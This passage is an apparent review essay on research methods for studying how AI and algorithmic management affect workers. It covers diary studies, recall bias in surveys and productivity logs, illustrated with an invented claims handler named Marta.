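
The most thorough daily evidence concerns scheduling. Ananat and Gassman-Pines (2021), in *Work Schedule Unpredictability*, asked 92 parents of children aged two to seven who worked in low-wage hourly jobs to complete one survey a day for 30 days. They analysed 2,221 daily reports, about 80 per cent of the possible total. Employers changed the schedule unexpectedly on 13.3 per cent of days, and 87 per cent of the parents had at least one such change. Parents reported worse moods and sleep on those days than they did on other days.

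In 2017 Emeryville, California, began requiring large retail and food-service employers to give two weeks' notice of shifts and to pay workers for later changes. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022) used the law to study what happens when schedules become more predictable. They surveyed parents before it took effect, during a period without fines, and again under full enforcement.

The researchers recruited participants with unusual care. They chose businesses at random from the city's list of shops and restaurants, visited them at random times, and looked for hourly workers with young children. Of the 170 eligible people they met, 96 joined, which they estimate was one in six of all such workers in the city's shops and restaurants. Most AI diary studies rely on volunteers or on the researchers' own contacts.

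In each of the three waves, parents answered a daily text-message survey for 30 days. They reported when they had started and stopped work, whether those were their scheduled hours and, if not, when they had learned of the change. They also reported how much of the day they had felt "fretful, angry, irritable, anxious, or depressed" and how well they had slept the night before. A parent who answered every text could earn $78 in the first wave and $114 in the third. The share who completed all 30 surveys rose from 61 to 80 per cent, but by then only 71 of the original 96 were taking part, and they were probably more diligent than those who had left.

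Businesses below a certain size were exempt from the law, and their workers served as the comparison group. The effect of the law is the change among covered workers minus the change among exempt ones:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (exempt after − exempt before)

In an invented example, schedule changes fall from 14 to 9 per cent of days in covered jobs and stay at 10 per cent in exempt ones, so the estimated effect is −5 percentage points. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affected both equally, such as a busy Christmas. The analysis also compared each person with themselves over time, so the result could not come from more cheerful people moving into covered jobs.

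Ananat and colleagues estimate that the law reduced schedule changes by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on how they defined the period after it, and chance could explain some of those estimates. Covered parents worked fewer days but longer on each, so their total hours hardly changed. Under full enforcement, their sleep difficulties fell by nearly 0.28 standard deviations compared with those of exempt workers. Their moods improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

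A detectable effect on mood was unlikely. Suppose that a schedule change makes a bad mood 20 percentage points more likely that day. Removing such changes from 5.5 per cent of days would reduce the share of days with a bad mood by 1.1 percentage points (0.055 × 20). Parents reported some bad mood on 42 per cent of days, and a study of 78 parents could not detect so small a change.

The improvement in sleep is too large to have come only from the 5.5 per cent of days on which a change no longer happened. Sleep on each of those days would have had to improve by about 0.28 ÷ 0.055, or five standard deviations, which is hardly possible on a ten-point scale. If the improvement is real, sleep must have improved on ordinary nights too. Perhaps parents slept better because they knew next week's shifts, or because they had fewer working days to get up for.

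Comparing one person's good and bad days would miss an effect that is present every day. The same could happen with AI. If Marta lies awake because the firm might replace her with the assistant, she will also lie awake after days when she didn't use it, and her diary will show no difference between days with AI and days without.

Parents reported by text when a shift changed, but not whether a manager or a program had changed it, so these studies show the effect of unpredictable hours, not of scheduling software. The finding applies little to people who choose their own AI tools, because those tools don't set their hours. The method is more useful here, since a firm that changes its AI rules in some offices before others could run the same comparison.

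A much larger survey by the Shift Project covered 27,792 hourly workers at 80 big US retail and food companies. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* reports that workers' wellbeing was more strongly related to the stability of their schedules than to their hourly wage. But the survey compares different people, and workers who were already struggling may get the worst schedules. The Duke Center for Child and Family Policy has since extended the daily texts to around 1,000 service workers, though the questions soon shifted towards food and income because of the pandemic.

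### Couriers who feel watched

Delivery apps manage couriers' work. In *The Food App is Watching You*, Verelst, De Cooman and Verbruggen (2022) recruited Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Takeaway riders in Belgium through flyers on the street and on social media. Riders who worked at least four hours a week first answered a general questionnaire. Over eight days, they then filled in up to four short diaries, each straight after work. They received a €10 voucher for the whole study.

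Of the 84 riders who completed the first questionnaire, 51 filled in at least two diaries, 196 in total. Those 51 riders completed 96 per cent of their possible diaries, but the figure for all 84 riders is between 58 and 68 per cent. Riders who were fed up with the apps may have been the ones who dropped out.

In each diary, riders rated how closely the app had controlled them that day, for instance how far they agreed that they had felt under "constant surveillance and control". They also rated how meaningful their work had been. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of control went with 0.29 points less meaning. Control typically varied by about 0.7 points around a rider's own average, so on a day when the app felt unusually controlling, meaning was about 0.2 points lower. This is slightly larger than the daily change in alienation that Hai and colleagues found among hotel staff who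 worked more with AI.

Verelst and colleagues expected control to reduce meaning by reducing riders' skill variety, their sense of completing a whole task and their sense that the task mattered. They found no reliable link between control and any of these. For skill variety the estimate was +0.08, with a margin of about 0.4 either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on meaning.

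Riders could offset some of the control by shaping the job themselves, for instance by taking on extra tasks or talking to customers. On days when they did a lot of this, more control went with greater use of skill, while on days when they did little, it went with less.

About 77 per cent of the variation in control was between riders, some of whom felt watched nearly all the time. Comparing each rider's days cannot show how that constant supervision affects them. The researchers also did not adjust for how busy each day was, although they suggest that the apps monitor riders more closely when demand and supply are out of balance. A busy day might therefore make a rider feel both watched and disenchanted.

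The diary also measured how controlled riders felt, not the platform's rules, so it could not distinguish a day when the app sent more instructions from a day when a tired rider was more bothered by them. Marta's reports on an assistant she had chosen would have the same problem, although she could at least close it.

### Stress after every call

Call centres have long used software to assign work and kept detailed logs of it. *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long study in 2023 of 18 of the 24 agents at a South Korean city government's call centre. After every call, the agents rated their stress, their mood and how far they had put on the emotions that the job demands. They also gave baseline ratings before work each morning. Wristbands recorded their heart rates, desk sensors measured carbon dioxide, and the centre's server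 logged when each call began, how long it lasted and what it was about.

The researchers then trained models to predict the stress ratings. Information about the call itself was the most useful, and NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* lists the call's length, the type of inquiry and the agent's typed notes among the strongest predictors. Data from the five minutes around a call worked about as well as data matched exactly to its start and end. Longer periods worked much worse because they covered several calls. Models fitted to one agent did better than a general model once they had enough of her data.

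Studies of AI should therefore record the task as well as the tool. If the kind of call largely determines how a call-centre agent feels afterwards, the kind of letter may affect Marta's feelings more than having help with it does. The finding about time periods is harder to apply. A call has a clear beginning and end, but a developer may have three AI agents running at once, so no stretch of time belongs to only one of them.

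The study doesn't show whether the software caused any of the stress, because the agents had no days without the routing system that assigned their calls. Its 18 participants, 17 of them women, all worked in one room.

Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found better call quality when employees were assessed electronically at shorter intervals. A manager who looked only at call quality would check more often, whatever the agents felt, but feelings are also connected to output. Wijngaards cites research in which call-centre workers at a large UK telecoms firm made about 13 per cent more sales in weeks when they reported being happy than in less happy weeks.

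### Advice and instructions

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has compared workplaces where people may overrule AI with workplaces where they must obey it. *AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022) reports the research, which began with a review of existing studies. In diary studies, workers then told stories about how AI had changed their jobs, soon after the events and without an interviewer present. Bell followed these with semi-structured interviews to test the themes that emerged and explore unusual answers. She grouped the technologies by use and drew the themes about job quality from what the workers had told her. She did all the research remotely because of the pandemic.

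The participants were customer service agents in India, data annotators in a country in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States. Their diaries contained stories, not daily ratings, so researchers can't use them to calculate a within-person effect. The diaries are more useful for understanding why people felt as they did.

The Indian agents used software that listened to calls and suggested solutions in pop-up windows, or warned them to slow down or speak more quietly. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* reports that some employers treated these prompts as suggestions, while others expected agents to follow them except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups remembered times when the AI was wrong. Those who could use their own judgement felt they had more autonomy and more control over the quality of their service.

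The agents used the same kind of software, so their experiences probably differed because of their employers' rules. But the firms may also have differed in pay, management or the difficulty of their calls, and the agents had not chosen their firms at random.

Some call-centre employers used the AI's assessment of a call only for coaching, and agents took what made sense to them. Others used it directly in performance reviews, although the scores often left out the context of the call. An agent who is allowed to ignore a prompt but loses points each time she does has much less freedom than that permission suggests. Doellgast surveyed 2,100 call-centre workers in *Making call center jobs better*, which Partnership on AI cites as evidence that punitive monitoring increases their stress.

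How often people reject the AI's suggestions is a poor measure of that freedom, because good suggestions give them little reason to. Suppose two agents each receive 100 prompts:

| | Agent who may ignore prompts | Agent who must follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts she thinks are wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong prompts she departs from | 8 | 1 |
| Departures as a share of all prompts | 8% | 1% |
| Departures as a share of prompts she thinks wrong | 80% | 10% |

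In an activity log, both agents seem to accept nearly every prompt. The last row shows the difference, but filling it in requires asking each agent, for a sample of prompts, whether she thought the prompt was wrong and what she did. This may stop working after a while, because an agent who can't act on her doubts may stop looking for mistakes.

American warehouse workers had the least room to deviate from the system's requirements. One described software that timed every task and tracked her between tasks and when she went for water or to the bathroom. If she fell behind, she stayed stressed until she was ahead of the target again, because people at her firm commonly lost their jobs for missing it. She and her colleagues lifted less safely to keep up.

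Other workers liked what AI did for them. Some warehouse staff took pride in making fewer errors, and the Indian agents had less eye strain once the software entered data for them. Most of the African annotators preferred the new tool, which completed outlines they had once drawn point by point, even though they disliked correcting its mistakes. They also had no strict targets for that part of the job. Workers at all three sites mostly said AI had made the work less challenging. Many welcomed this, but many others regretted it.

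### When the worker picks the tool

People who choose their own AI assistant can stop using it when it annoys them, which the annotators could not always do. This freedom makes them better off, but their reports are harder to interpret because their diaries will mostly cover occasions when they expected AI to help. If the annotators had been free to annotate the awkward images by hand, they would probably have rated the same tool higher.

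Some kinds of control disappear when workers choose the tool themselves. In *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers' Technostress*, Cram, Wiener and colleagues (2022) distinguish guiding control, which steers drivers as they work, from gatekeeping control, which restricts their access to work, and examine whether drivers experience each as a challenge or a threat. An assistant Marta chose may guide her letters, but it can't stop her from writing them. Findings about the fear of losing access to work should therefore apply poorly to chosen assistants, though findings about guidance should apply somewhat better.

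But her employer can bring much of the control back without changing the tool. If her target rises from 22 files a day to 30 because colleagues with AI manage 30, she has to use it even if the policy makes it optional. She may still answer yes to the survey question "Are you free to decide whether to use AI?" It would be more informative to ask her what would happen if she did today's work without AI, and whether she would finish by five.

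A worker who directs AI agents does some of what software does in algorithmic management. She gives the instructions and judges the output, so her experience may resemble a supervisor's more than that of a courier managed by an app. Whether she feels in control probably depends on who sets the pace of her work, and agents that stop every few minutes to ask for approval could end up setting it.

### Getting used to less control

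Delivery riders often have formal freedom but little control in practice. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (2026), a review, notes that riders can accept orders flexibly, but that order allocation, route planning and ratings still shape their work. From 37 interviews about food delivery, Kougiannou concludes that the autonomy of gig work is an illusion, both for those who depend on it and for those with another main job. *Life against algorithmic management* (2025) uses the phrase "anxious freedom" for riders who see their work as flexible but still feel trapped in it. Cameron, Conzon and Lam argue in *Selling the self* (2025) that platforms also encourage people to think of themselves as free by presenting the work as entrepreneurship.

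These riders feel the contradiction, which would be harder to detect if the feeling faded. Braverman's main example in his chapter on how workers get used to new methods was Ford. In 1913 men left the new assembly line so fast that the company had to hire several times as many people as it kept. It then more than doubled the basic wage, to five dollars a day, and workers stayed, although the line gave them no more control than before.

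Marta might adapt to her queue of drafts in the same way. Suppose a researcher had followed her from the start, with these invented results:

| | Before the queue | One month after | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters whose wording and outcome she decides | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Felt autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

A diary study that began after a year would show a fairly contented worker. It would also show no within-person effect of control, because her control would no longer vary from day to day and its low level would already be part of her personal average. The evidence of the loss is in the first column, which covers the period before most studies begin.

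None of the diary studies of couriers, hourly workers or AI users followed both felt autonomy and actual control for long enough to see whether this happens, so it remains a reasonable suspicion. A group's average can also recover without anybody adapting. If 100 workers average 4.0 on felt autonomy and the 30 who rated it 2 resign, the remaining 70 average about 4.9. Following the same people, including those who leave, would distinguish adaptation from the effect of resignations.

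One reply is that felt autonomy is what matters, since people can willingly follow instructions whose reasons they accept. Marta may have decided that routine letters were never worth her judgement, and a researcher who insists she has lost something would be replacing her considered opinion with a theory. Her days also feel better than they did in the first month, which is a real gain in experienced wellbeing.

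This argument is a good reason to measure felt autonomy, but a weaker reason to measure only that. Amartya Sen pointed out that people who live with lasting deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor guide to what they lack. Control also has uses that don't depend on how it feels. An agent who can overrule a wrong prompt can protect the customer. A handler who still decides letters gets practice at deciding them, and the one in the table now does this a third as often as before. If the firm later makes the queue faster, Marta won't be able to slow it down, however comfortable she has become.

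Researchers can measure felt autonomy and actual control over the same period. To measure felt autonomy, they need to ask the kind of momentary question described earlier, in short bursts before the system is introduced and for at least a year afterwards. To measure actual control, they can read the written rules, check the logs for who made the final decision on each file, and record what happened to people who declined a shift or overruled the software. The two measures have different scales, so researchers can't meaningfully subtract one from the other. They only need to check whether felt autonomy rises while the record of decisions shows no change in actual control.

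Marta's standards may still have changed, so that a 4.9 now means less freedom than it once did. Researchers can check this by asking her, in every round, to rate the same invented job, such as that of a clerk who has to approve each draft unless a supervisor agrees to a change. If she rates the clerk's freedom a 2 before the queue and a 4 a year later, her idea of a free worker has changed, and part of the recovery in her own ratings comes from that change.

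## What surveys and interviews show, and how memory shapes the answers

When the firm surveys its staff in November, it also asks Marta, "How has the AI assistant changed how much you enjoy your job?" To answer, she has to recall how her work feels now, reconstruct how it felt before the spring with no record of her feelings in February, and judge how much of the difference the assistant caused. Much of the best-known evidence on AI and wellbeing consists of answers like hers.

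### How people answer questions about past feelings

*Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) distinguishes the emotion a person is feeling from that person's beliefs about emotion. Which of the two people report depends on the period they are asked about. People asked about this moment can report the feeling itself, and people asked about today can remember particular moments. Over several weeks those memories fade. According to *Misremembering Solitude*, people fill the gaps with general beliefs such as "I am a happy person". It reports that self-described extraverts remember more good feeling than they reported at the time, citing evidence that includes Barrett (1997), which compared 90 days of momentary ratings with what participants later recalled.

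Beliefs about groups of people can also affect the answers. Robinson and Barrett (2010) note that two reviews found larger emotional differences between men and women in studies that asked about emotion in general, in the past or in imagined situations. Opinions about AI may affect how people reconstruct yesterday, and could affect their accounts of a whole year even more.

*Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* explains that people also reconstruct past feelings based on how they now judge the events. If Marta learns in October that a letter the assistant drafted in June led to a complaint, she may remember June as more stressful than it was.

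People also give extra weight to the most intense and final moments when they remember an experience, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute, and on another occasion for a minute followed by 30 seconds in slightly warmer water. Most people chose to repeat the longer version, although it involved more pain in total, because it ended less painfully. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 results on the rule in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022). Peaks and endings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later evaluations, and predicted them about as well as the average of the whole experience did. The length of the experience made almost no difference.

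That last finding matters for AI, which often changes how long a task takes. Suppose the assistant cuts the time Marta spends on dull routine letters from four hours a day to one, without making them any more pleasant. Random prompts would record the change, but if somebody asks her how she feels about routine letters, she may give the same answer as last year.

### How far the answers are off

*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested memory in daily life. The researchers prompted 1,889 people in Germany and Poland four or five times a day for four weeks and collected 131,575 reports. They then asked participants to look back, and varied the wording of the question.

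| Question at the end | Correlation with the person's average happiness in the prompts | How far recalled anxiety exceeded the prompted average |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | 0.68 | No comparable figure |
| How happy were you over the past four weeks? | 0.58 | 1.20 standard deviations |
| What was your average answer to the prompts? | 0.74 | 0.67 standard deviations |

People remembered being about a third of a standard deviation happier than they had reported, and much more anxious and stressed. If this applies to work, a survey about AI-related stress will overstate how much stress people felt at the time.

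The peak-end rule was weak. For the general question, each person's average explained 45.7 per cent of the variation in answers, and adding the happiest moment and the last moment raised this to only 48.1 per cent. For the question about the average answer, those two moments made no detectable difference. These results are compatible with the large correlation Alaybek and colleagues found, because people with happier averages also tend to have happier peaks and endings.

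The participants were mostly women, many were students, and none were asked about work. They had also just rated their moods for a month, which probably made them better at estimating an average than most survey respondents. Still, the wording made answers about anxiety so much more accurate that survey designers could copy it. "On average over the past four weeks, how tense were you while working?" is likely to draw a more accurate answer than "Has work been stressful?"

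A person's mood while answering may also affect the answers. Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on their research into this effect. In the best-known experiment, from 1983, people called on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives than people called on rainy days, unless the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Later studies with far larger samples found little or no effect of the weather. A firm can probably ignore the weather when scheduling a survey, but it would be unwise to send one on an afternoon when the AI assistant has crashed.

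### Asking workers whether AI has improved their jobs

The OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports that workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effects on performance and working conditions. Four in five workers said that AI had improved their performance, and three in five said that it had increased their enjoyment of work, according to the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*.

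The fieldwork took place in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT, so the answers concern older kinds of AI. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) reanalysed only the answers from workers whose firms had adopted AI, about 73 per cent of whom used it themselves. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more likely one group was than the other to report an improvement, after adjusting for education, sector, country and other characteristics.

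| What AI had improved | Share of workers who said so | AI users compared with non-users | Workers satisfied with their jobs compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health and wellbeing | 52% | +11 | +19 |
| Enjoyment of the job | 59% | +20 | +18 |
| Physical health and safety | 55% | +8 | +15 to 16 |

The comparison between users and non-users is weaker than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. Users reported how AI had changed their own mental health or enjoyment, while non-users reported how it had changed the mental health or enjoyment of workers in their company. Nakavachara then counted "no effect", "worsened" and "don't know" together as no improvement. Non-users probably chose "don't know" more often, since few people know how their colleagues' mental health has changed, and this would widen the gap even if AI had no effect. Because of this grouping,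 the 52 per cent figure also doesn't show whether AI harmed almost nobody or a large minority.

The last column suggests that workers' general outlook affects their answers. Workers who liked their jobs were at least 15 points more likely to say that AI had improved their physical safety, twice the gap between users and non-users. Safer work may make people more satisfied, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. A satisfied worker who doesn't clearly remember how safe the job was three years ago may give the more favourable answer.

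### Time saved in Korea

Suh and Oh designed their survey to rely less on overall impressions. In May and June 2025, they questioned 5,512 Korean workers, selected and weighted to represent the country's workforce. Participants first picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation, then said how generative AI had changed the weekly time each task took. People can probably estimate the time for one kind of report more accurately than the effect of AI on their whole job.

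In the survey, 51.8 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work at some time, and 37.4 per cent had done so in the past week. Those who had used it in the past week saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though about half of them saved roughly nothing. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the average saving was 1.4 per cent.

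Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. They conclude that workers take most of the gain as leisure on the job.

The correlation is poor evidence for that conclusion. Suppose Marta writes letters faster with AI and uses the time to write more of them, so she reports more output and the same hours. Tomas writes the same number of letters as before and then stops, so he reports fewer hours and the same output. AI has made both more productive, but the one who saved time isn't the one who produced more. People's guesses about their output before AI are also likely to be rough, and random errors push a correlation towards zero.

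The direct estimate of leisure is more useful. Among users, the share of working time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. By a rough calculation, that is just over a third of the time saved. Users may have spent the rest on other tasks or worked shorter hours, or they may have been reluctant to report idle time in a survey.

Satisfaction rose more with saved time than with extra output. Workers rated how generative AI had changed their job satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had saved 10 per cent of their time scored about 0.4 points higher than those who had saved none, while 10 per cent more output went with an increase of less than 0.1 points. Each worker reported satisfaction, time saved and output in one sitting, so those who like AI may have overstated all three. But enthusiasm alone would not easily explain why the difference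 in satisfaction was so much larger for time than for output.

### Enjoyable tasks and tiring ones

An assistant could save Marta time and still take over the part of the job she likes. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate computer-based tasks they knew well, 171 in all, on measures including how much freedom each task allowed and how happy it made them. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They used a patent-based index to classify tasks as exposed to AI or not.

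Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting people face to face, building relationships and social connection. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, they got the same results except for creativity, so the creativity result depends on the language model's ratings.

These are general opinions about tasks, such as how satisfying a task would be. A worker may think drafting is creative and still be bored most of the time they do it. Exposure also means only that AI could do a task or speed it up. If Marta enjoys writing letters and the assistant drafts them, she may lose that pleasure, or she may enjoy letters more because the tedious paragraphs are gone. To find out, a researcher would have to ask her how she felt while working on letters with and without the assistant, as in day reconstruction.

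Software developers' complaints are more often about checking AI's work. In *At What Cost?*, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing AI-written code is a form of labour that productivity figures rarely include, and warn of "oversight fatigue". Their position paper has no new data, but summarises a questionnaire of 39 software professionals in Brazil and another of 99 programmers. Most respondents in both saw no immediate threat to their jobs, although about half of the 99 programmers worried about the future, particularly for entry-level jobs.

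Guizani and colleagues propose measuring burnout, stress and job satisfaction with established survey scales. These scales could show that developers are more exhausted than they were last year, but not whether checking code or deadlines caused it. To separate the two, researchers would also need to know how long each developer spent checking code each day and how tired they were that evening.

### Loneliness after three days with AI

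The most cited evidence that AI makes workers lonely comes from *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023), the project with Taiwanese engineers and Indonesian consultants. None of its four parts followed anyone from day to day, although the three-week schedule in Taiwan makes it look like a diary study.

| Study | Participants | How AI use varied | Period the loneliness questions covered | Extra loneliness |
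|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 engineers, Taiwan | By the engineers' own report | The past week | 0.28 points for each point of AI use |
| 2 | 120 property consultants, Indonesia | By lot, as much AI as possible or none for three days | The past three days | 2.10 points |
| 3 | 214 workers, United States, online | By lot, a business game with or without AI | Right now | 0.53 points |
| 4 | 294 employees of a technology company, Malaysia | By lot, as in Indonesia | The past three days | 0.70 points |

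Engineers in Taiwan reported their AI use in the first week and their loneliness in the second, and their coworkers and relatives gave reports in the third. Each question was asked only once, so researchers can't compare the same engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter AI use. Multiplying the link between AI use and loneliness by the link between loneliness and insomnia gives about 0.1 points more insomnia for each extra point of AI use, an effect as small as those in the diaries.

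In the Indonesian experiment, Tang and colleagues sent the questionnaire after the three working days. The AI group reported about as much contact with coworkers as the other group, so AI hadn't simply replaced conversation.

The effect of 2.10 points is three times the one in Malaysia, where the researchers gave the same instructions, and some of it may be an artefact. Consultants who were told to use AI for three days and then asked about loneliness could have guessed what the study was about. The published correlations also imply that about 75 per cent of the AI group were men, compared with about 49 per cent of the other group. Random assignment would produce a gap that wide less than 1 per cent of the time. Men and women differed too little in loneliness for the imbalance to explain the result, but it does raise doubts about the assignment.

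The American study has a larger problem of this kind. It measured loneliness in the moment, but the AI group was seven or eight years older on average and had scored much lower on avoidance of close relationships before the game began. Random assignment of 214 people would almost never produce such differences, so either the assignment went wrong or the printed table contains errors. The same table shows that people who had worked with AI planned to drink slightly less after work than the others and expected to sleep about equally well. Tang and colleagues count the study as support because lonelier participants planned to drink more and expected to sleep worse.

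The Malaysian result is therefore probably the best guide to the size of the effect, though the two groups did not fully follow their instructions. Employees told to avoid AI still averaged 3.52 on the scale of AI use, against 5.09 for the others, so avoiding it completely might have a larger effect. All four studies date from 2021 and 2022, when AI at work mostly meant systems for tasks such as forecasting, matching clients with properties and estimating prices. People may feel differently after three days with an assistant that converses fluently.

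A short questionnaire on each of the three evenings would have taken little effort. If loneliness was high on the first evening and then faded, the consultants were probably reacting to a strange instruction. If it grew, a month of such work might be much worse than three days.

### Work that grew without orders

Interviews can reveal changes that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months. Ye regularly watched people work on site, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts that they had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work.

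They found that AI intensified work, often without anybody asking employees to do more. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, times that had been breaks. They also did several things at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Ye fears a cycle in which extra output raises expectations, which then require more output.

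Few experience-sampling studies would have caught all of this. Prompts that stop at six o'clock miss work done in the evening, and a question about the current task can't show that someone else used to do it.

People spoke of momentum and of being able to do more when they described prompting and experimenting. But when they considered their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye was most surprised by this contrast.

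One explanation is that memory exaggerates strain, as it did for the participants in Scharbert and colleagues' study. Another is that each moment was enjoyable but the lost breaks added up to exhaustion. The interviews can't settle this, because employees gave both kinds of description from memory. Prompts sent at random times could, if they continued for several months and included questions about tiredness. The tiredness reported in response to the prompts would stay level under the first explanation and rise under the second, while recollections would get worse under both.

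Ye and Ranganathan also can't show how much of the extra work AI caused, because they had no similar company without AI for comparison, and technology companies often ask more of their staff for other reasons. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict the time savings in Korea, since they studied a small firm where everybody has broad access to AI, while the Korean result covers a national workforce in which half the users saved no time. Averages like the Korean one can also hide a minority whose work is intensifying, and some Korean users did report that AI had lengthened their tasks.

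### Surveys and diaries together

The OECD survey makes AI look better for workers than the diaries do, partly because survey respondents judge whether things have improved on balance, while diary keepers can record more learning and more overload on the same day. Marta might fairly answer "improved a little" after a year of such days.

The surveys also mostly compare people who use AI with people who don't, whereas repeated reports can compare the same person at different times. In Korea, Suh and Oh found that more motivated workers were more likely to adopt AI, and motivated workers probably answer other questions differently too.

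Surveys are much better than diary studies at showing how many people something affects. A diary study of 229 hotel employees can't show what share of a country's workers use AI, or which groups never do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey to show that workers in many occupations use generative AI, but that in most of those occupations fewer than half have adopted it. A sample of volunteers could not have established this. Repeating a survey with the same wording also shows trends, as long as "AI" still means roughly the same thing to respondents.

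A single survey question can also pick up a steady fear of replacement, which comparing one person's answers from day to day would miss. Surveys are less useful for measuring lost skills, since people may not notice the loss.

Surveys are the right instrument for finding out how people judge their jobs, even when researchers could use prompts instead. Labour economists have known since the 1970s that job satisfaction helps predict who will quit. *Memorable meals*, a paper on memory and everyday experience, suggests this is likely because people consult their memories of past experiences when they decide what to do next. Participants in the cold-water experiment did the same when they chose the longer trial.

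Suppose a rival insurer offers Marta a job in December. She will ask herself what kind of year it has been rather than add up her moods hour by hour. If one dreadful Friday with the assistant weighs too heavily in her answer, it will also weigh too heavily in her decision. An employer who wants to know whether she will leave should therefore ask for her overall judgement, even if prompts would give a fairer picture of her days. She may also leave because she doubts that the firm will need claims handlers in five years, which might never show in her ratings of a single afternoon.

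## Productivity measures and activity logs

Without asking Marta, her manager can learn that she closed 31 files. Output counts and activity logs don't depend on memory or mood, so they avoid many of the errors in surveys and diaries. Most of the recent evidence comes from software developers, because the systems they work in record who took nearly every step and when.

### What the counts include

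A developer saves a set of related changes to a program as a commit. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request so that colleagues can check the changes and merge them into the main version. The team periodically packages the program as a numbered release for its users. Firms count commits, pull requests and releases, as well as closed tasks, such as bug reports or insurance claims, and the hours people spend in an application.

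| Count | What can raise it besides more useful work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code and commits | Wordy code, or an AI agent that commits often | Design, meetings, mentoring |
| Pull requests | Splitting one piece of work into two | The time colleagues spend checking |
| Tasks closed | Choosing the easy ones | Difficulty and quality |
| Releases | Releasing small changes more often | Whether anybody uses the product |
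| Hours in an application | Leaving a window open | Phone calls, reading on paper, work on another device |

AI has widened the gap between these counts and what a firm wants from its staff. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa's models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output, though other METR staff disagree.

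### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data, but none of its employees took part in the analysis.

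Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The order itself had little direct effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on starting to use AI, then kept rising with use. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimate that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Output also rose for everybody in early 2026, and the data aren't enough to determine how much of that rise came from AI. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the 1.5 estimate is also uncertain.

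The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests as a whole. The developers therefore seem to have produced more, although some of the extra lines may only be wordier code.

The main burden fell on the people who reviewed the code. The company's pull requests multiplied by 3.1 but its reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

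The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the year went well by the company's measures. But a developer who spends more of the afternoon approving code without comment has a different job from the year before, closer to Marta's queue of drafts. The records can't show whether reviewers trusted the code or had given up trying to keep pace with it.

### Much more code, slightly more software

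*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. It combined public records with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI tools in the study. Each developer who adopted AI was matched with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

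The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete code as people type, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own.

| Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3× | 3.9× | 2.8× | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.3× |

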